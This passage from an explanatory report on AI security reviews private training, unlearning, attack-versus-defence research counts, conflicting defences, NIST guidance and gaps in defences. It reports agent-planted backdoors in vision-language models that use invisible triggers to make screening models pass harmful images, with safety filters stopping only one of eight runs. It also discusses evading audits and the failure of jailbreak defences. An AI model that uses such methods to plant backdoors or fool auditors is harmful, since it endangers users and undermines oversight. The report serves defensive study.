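4. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
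5. Change the weights using the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

The limit in the third step stops an unusual example from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides whether the example was included. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, gradient limits alone only delayed extraction in two of the models. Adding noise stopped it in their tests. However, they planted only 80 values at the highest repetition level, so extracting none in one training run can't rule out a true extraction rate of up to about 4%.

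Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the total privacy loss grows. Random batches slow this growth because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. The developer chooses how much noise to add and how many steps to run so that the total stays within the planned ε.

The noise affects every weight, so its total size grows with the model. A larger batch helps because the useful part of the gradients adds up over more examples while the noise stays the same. The blog post *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) therefore advises training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

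### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends on what the developer counts as one record, which may be a short run of text, a whole document, or everything one person wrote. If a secret appears in k separate records, the ε that applies to it is k times as large. For the ten-digit number in the example, three copies at ε = 8 would remove the guarantee. The values that Noor and colleagues planted 50 times also had no meaningful formal protection, so the failure to extract them is only a test result.

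*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) used about 80,000 emails sent by 148 people at the energy company Enron, an average of about 540 each. Protecting single emails at ε = 2 would give a typical person's whole mailbox no useful guarantee, so the researchers protected each person's emails as one unit. This reduces the model's performance much more, because the noise has to hide about 1/148 of the data instead of 1/80,000.

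Even this protects only the people who wrote the emails. If ten employees mention a colleague's illness, that information is spread across ten protected units. The researchers left out received and forwarded messages because emails with several authors need more complex treatment.

### How capable are privately trained models?

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, has 1 billion weights and was then the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. No larger successor appears to have come out by December 2026. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the protected unit is about two pages of text. A longer document may fill several sequences, and the developers included some documents up to seven times. Seven copies would raise ε to 14, which gives almost no protection against membership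 inference.

They trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps, roughly 53 trillion tokens in all. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model of this size would train on only 20 billion. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had shown how to balance computing power, privacy and ability in such training.

VaultGemma's developers then tested about a million samples from its training data with the usual 50-token method. They detected no memorisation, even counting near matches, whereas every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The table shows how much ability VaultGemma lost in exchange.

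| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from its newer training recipe, but the large loss on trivia is expected from private training. The privacy guarantee stops the model from reliably learning a fact that appears in only one sequence, whether that fact is a patient's diagnosis or the date of a battle.

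Private models make false claims about facts they haven't learned, rather than just leaving them out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims automatically. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3. GPT-2, which was released before the source articles were written, scored 39.1%.

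Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Before training on recent AI topics, a model with 6 billion weights got 32.9% of its claims about them right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the score was 31.6%, slightly below the starting score. The model therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics at a privacy level that still gives almost no guarantee against membership inference. Private fine-tuning is better suited to learning a skill that many records demonstrate, such as sorting messages by subject, than to learning rare facts.

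Fine-tuning is also where developers have used differential privacy with larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the base model memorised earlier can still leak.

### Removing data after training

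Someone may ask a developer to remove their data from a model that has already been trained. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, which could take months for a large model. If the developer had trained separate models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence against poisoning, only the model trained on that person's data would need retraining.

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights and is meant to remove a person's data without retraining the model from scratch. A common approach is to raise the loss on the person's records while training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. The model may then stop producing the information when asked, but traces of it can remain in the weights.

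Further training, even on unrelated text, can bring back hidden information, as it did with hazardous knowledge in the circuit-breaker models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led models to reproduce long passages of *The Handmaid's Tale*, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories led to almost no such copying. The paper also cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on text containing personal details had an effect similar to that of the Woolf novels.

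The book experiments are only indirect evidence about unlearning, because they used commercial models that normally avoid reciting such text rather than models from which someone had tried to remove it. But they do show that a text can remain in a model's weights even when the model doesn't produce it.

This makes unlearning hard to check. Membership tests are too weak to confirm that a large model has forgotten one record, and Cooper and colleagues stress that a failed extraction test isn't evidence against memorisation. A more demanding check would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated text and then test it again.

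The company with the coding agent can avoid much of this trouble by deleting passwords, access keys and customer records from its code before fine-tuning. That would also leave less for malicious code in a downloaded model package to steal.

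## Where does defence lag furthest behind attack, and why?

Unlike private training, most model-level defences have no proven guarantee. The evidence for them comes from tests against known attacks, and their results often get worse when independent researchers test them. This may be because researchers put more effort into breaking models than into protecting them. In May 2026, Zhang checked this explanation by counting papers.

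### What the paper counts show

Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research into attacks and defences. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by an average of 2.15 to 1.

The balance depends heavily on the subject. The table shows the three most attack-heavy and the three most defence-heavy of the 16 reviews.

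| Subject of the review | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs made without access to the weights | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private facts about training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Membership inference against language models | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Filters against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Certified defences against hostile inputs | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |
| Simple models with differential privacy | 0 | 31 | 0 |

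Some of this imbalance is inevitable because a review of attacks mostly cites attacks, so the overall ratio depends on which reviews are in the sample. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the first review in the table lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the one on certified defences raises it to 1.92. The average of 2.15 across 15 surveys gives small surveys as much weight as large ones. Pooling the papers from those surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. Attacks outnumber defences in all of these calculations, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

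Attack papers outnumber defence papers by a much wider margin at security conferences and journals than at AI ones. Zhang counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers at security venues (2.10 to 1), compared with 332 and 297 at AI venues (1.12 to 1). Four leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had slightly more defence papers than attack papers, but the main computer vision conferences had between 4.64 and 17 attack papers for every defence paper.

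Citation counts reflect what review writers chose to discuss, which may differ from what the field produced. They miss recent work and treat a defence that protects millions of people the same as one that fails within a month. They also do not show whether criminals use the attacks. NIST describes a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector was unsure about. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, but the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, not the mathematical searches common in the research literature.

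One objection to the call for more defence research is that a young field should concentrate on attacks, since nobody can defend against a threat they don't understand. Zhang accepts this for some newer subjects, but replies that researchers have already spent years studying adversarial examples, membership inference and model copying. Zhang adds that the gap between the numbers of attack and defence papers widened from 2017 to 2022, as the field matured. This second point is weaker, because in a growing field the gap can widen even if the ratio stays the same.

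The other objection is that researchers have already proposed enough defences, and the difficulty is getting organisations to use them. A defence may slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware, and more papers won't solve those problems. Zhang partly agrees and also calls for more investment in engineering and maintenance. But other people can't test or build on protections that companies develop privately. Zhang leaves open which incentives would produce more defence research.

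### Why attacks are easier to produce

An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt, without making the model much slower or less useful. If a defence has a 90% chance of holding against each of ten unrelated kinds of attack, it has only a 35% chance of holding against all ten (0.9¹⁰).

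People who discover a weakness keep the credit after developers fix it, whereas a new attack can discredit a defence almost immediately. Circuit breakers, for example, faced their first serious challenge after about a month.

Attacks are held to a lower standard than defences, which can make threats look greater than they are. Zhang gives the example of gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private records from the weight changes that participants send in federated learning. These attacks often work best when each change comes from a single record, which is unusually favourable to the attacker. The flawed tests of membership inference described earlier also made attacks look stronger than they were.

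Defences usually take more resources to build and test than attacks. A university researcher with fairly accessible laboratory equipment can work out parts of a neural network from a chip's power use, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip, which usually takes a manufacturer. NIST advises people who propose a defence to test it by trying to break it themselves, and acknowledges that this is difficult and slow. It adds that papers often use different assumptions and methods, so their results are hard to compare.

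Companies publish little about their own protections, so defence may look scarcer than it is. Zhang quotes a review of attacks that copy models from phones and other devices, in which the researchers said they were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Attack research depends less on company disclosure, because outsiders can find and publish weaknesses themselves.

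### Defences that weaken each other

A defence can stop one attack and still leave the model less secure by making another easier. Adversarial training is a well-documented example. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks that use a model to reconstruct its training images. If the model recognises faces, such an attack could reveal what someone looks like.

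With simple improvements, existing attacks recovered training images at 1.16 to 6.59 times the previous rate. The increase was largest for defences that had reported the strongest privacy. Under the improved attacks, the models that best resisted adversarial examples also leaked the most.

This is probably because a robust model relies on features that people can recognise. When an attacker searches for the image that the model most confidently identifies as a certain person, the result tends to look like that person. An ordinary model also responds to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so the same search may produce something closer to noise. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also attributes privacy to these fragile patterns.

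A similar conflict arises with membership inference. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models reveal more about their training data as they become more robust, and that certified defences have the same drawback. A hospital that hardened an image classifier against hostile inputs could therefore make it easier to find out whose scans it was trained on.

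The reverse conflict, in which private training reduces robustness, is less consistent. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites two studies in which private training made models more vulnerable to adversarial examples and a third showing that private models can also be robust.

Private training can help against a threat it wasn't designed for. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to classify sentences as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in some of the 67,349 training records and measured how often the backdoor worked.

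| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | almost 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Limiting each record's influence can suppress a small group of poisoned records, but when thousands push the model in the same direction, their combined influence still affects it. Researchers would recommend private training against backdoors if they tested only the first row, but call it useless if they tested only the last. The stricter setting also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

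Such side effects seem to be common in language models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 32 defended models for nine risks involving harmful output, bias and privacy. Of 166 comparisons between a defence and a risk it wasn't meant to address, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change in the risk, usually for the worse, and some risks more than doubled. A significant change can still be small, but chance alone would produce only about eight significant results at the usual 5% threshold.

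Meng and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data in four of the cases where a risk had risen, to check whether any further training would have raised the risk. The risks didn't rise in the same way, so the defences themselves were probably responsible. Some of the damage didn't show up in response to simple questions, only under stronger tests such as attempts to extract private data.

Some of these conflicts may be avoidable. Meng and colleagues looked for neurons that affected two risks in opposite directions, then kept the associated weights fixed while they trained the defence. In five cases, this cancelled between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in the second risk, and the defence still met its original target. A figure above 100% means the second risk ended up lower than before the defence. However, developers must know which risks to check to use this method, and Wang and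 Luan observe that researchers mostly study threats in isolation.

### Do AI agents widen the gap?

Until recently, planting a good backdoor in a model's weights took considerable expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) assigned this task to AI agents, using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agents targeted five open-weight vision-language models, which process both images and text. Three screen images for harmful content, and two answer questions about documents. The largest had 4.3 billion weights.

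The agents edited the weights directly, without training. They also designed the triggers, which were changes to an image too faint for a person to notice. The backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time on the screening models, which then passed images they should have blocked, and 78% to 100% of the time on the document models. Ordinary performance barely changed. Each successful run cost about $10 to $30 in fees, and the runs on the screening models took one to two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs.

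Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether quantisation would remove the backdoors. Two still worked almost perfectly at 4 bits, and one of those also survived at 8 bits. In most other cases, quantisation disabled the backdoor but badly damaged the model's ordinary answers. A company might notice the damage and discard the model, but it couldn't rely on quantisation to make the model safe.

An AI agent then audited the edited models. It could read the weights but couldn't run the models or compare them with the originals. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones, which is better than the agents in the Lazarus study, which missed between a quarter and a half of the edited checkpoints. But the sample was small. If the clean models were the five originals, an auditor that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

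No attacker in the experiment tried to fool the auditor. A real attacker could run a similar audit before publishing a model and revise the edits until the model passed. The defender cannot test the attacker's final version until it is published.

More generally, agents may help attackers more than defenders because agents work well when they can check their progress automatically. Each agent in *TrojanMaxxing* could submit an attempt and get scores for how often the backdoor worked and how well the model still did its normal job. Someone designing a defence has no equivalent score, because the attacks that matter most may not exist yet.

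Costs are less one-sided. An attacker can spend $30 on one model, while a site that hosts 100,000 checkpoints would have to audit them all, which would cost $1 million at $10 per audit. However, the site could share each result with everyone who downloads that model, which would be far cheaper than every company running its own audit.

Agents could also narrow the gap by making adaptive tests cheaper. The tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* relied partly on hundreds of human participants. If agents could do much of that work, developers would have less excuse for publishing a defence they had tested only against old attacks. For now, the evidence that agents can plant backdoors cheaply is stronger than the evidence that they can find backdoors designed to escape an audit.

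### What official guidance says

NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, appears to have had no new edition between March 2025 and December 2026, so it predates much of the research on language models described here. A presentation by Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, lists editions from 2023 and 2025 and another with no date.

In Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev said, "All models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use."

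NIST finds that three kinds of defence against altered inputs to predictive models have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses logical methods to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer, but it takes a lot of computation, doesn't work with every kind of calculation a network uses, and is hard to apply to large networks. NIST says all three methods involve a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

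In its guide, NIST is less optimistic about defences against poisoning and backdoors. Most backdoor defences are designed for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger. NIST cites tests on malware classifiers in which spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two methods for cleaning training data described earlier, failed against poisoned examples with correct labels. It calls designing models that can withstand supply-chain tampering a critical open problem.

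NIST points to a theoretical limit on defending language models. If a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. NIST still considers testing worthwhile because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers.

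NIST recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding application to limit the harm if an attacker controls its output. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST deliberately doesn't specify how much risk organisations should accept. It notes that they may have to choose between accuracy, robustness, privacy and fairness, since improving one can worsen another.

### Where the gap is greatest

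The table shows the state of defences against each main class of attack. "Not reported" means that public research doesn't document any use of a defence, though companies may have defences they don't disclose.

| Attack class | Certificate | Independent tests with stronger attacks | Models covered by the evidence | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Yes, for small changes | Adversarial training partly holds | Image classifiers | Not reported |
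| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Only with assumptions about how attacks fail | All three trained defences failed | Language models with 8 billion weights or more | Yes, mainly refusal training |
| Poisoned data | Yes, for limited numbers of documents | Two cleaning methods failed on malware classifiers | Mostly classifiers, some language models up to 3 billion weights | Ordinary data filtering |
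| Backdoors in finished models | None for language models | Many did much worse than first reported | Language models of about 8 billion weights | Scanners exist, routine use not reported |
| Changed files | Signatures reveal any change | Some file scanners failed, no break in signatures reported | Any size | Yes, but few users check |
| Flipped bits in memory | Yes, for single flips | Error correction failed on one type of card | Any size | Yes |
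| Retraining for misuse | None | No defence held without a large loss of ability | Mostly 7 to 8 billion weights | Refusal training, which attackers can remove |
| Copying through answers | None | Altered answers failed against persistent copiers | Small models, plus summaries from commercial ones | Yes, summaries of reasoning |
| Leaks of training data | Yes, for each protected record | The proof covers every attack on a protected record | 1 billion weights from scratch, several billion in fine-tuning | Yes, at Google |

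The paper counts are a poor guide to these gaps, because one method with a proof can matter more than dozens of papers. Hostile inputs made without access to the weights have the most lopsided ratio of attack to defence papers in Zhang's sample, yet certified defences against small changes to images don't depend on how the attacker found the change. Membership inference against language models also has far more attack papers than defence papers, but differential privacy can provably limit it. Jailbreak filters have more defence papers than attack papers, and adaptive attacks still get past them.

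For changed files and data leaks, the main problem is that most people don't use the existing defences. Few users check signatures, and most developers have been unwilling to use private training because it makes models less capable. These cases support the second objection to Zhang's argument, because another signature scheme would help less than software that blocks unsigned models from loading.

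Language models have few useful certificates against jailbreaks, and Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language among the field's main research gaps. The practical gap is smaller than the table suggests for a hosted chatbot, because its provider can add application-layer defences, but larger for a downloaded copy.

Defence lags furthest behind attack in preventing people from retraining open-weight models for misuse. No certificate guarantees that a model will resist retraining, and no defence in *TamperBench* held up without a large loss in the model's ability. Application-layer defences can't make up for this once the attacker has the weights.

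"Lag" may be the wrong word, since it implies that defenders could catch up. Complete protection may be out of reach, as Casper and colleagues argue, but defenders are also far from the more modest aim of making misuse take substantial resources. Filtering the training data is the most promising approach so far, though researchers disagree about whether its effect lasts.

The next largest gap is in defending against backdoors in finished models. A buyer who has no trusted original for comparison depends on scanners that independent researchers have hardly tested against attackers who know how the scanners work. This makes the size of the gap harder to judge than for open-weight misuse, where defences have been tested and failed.
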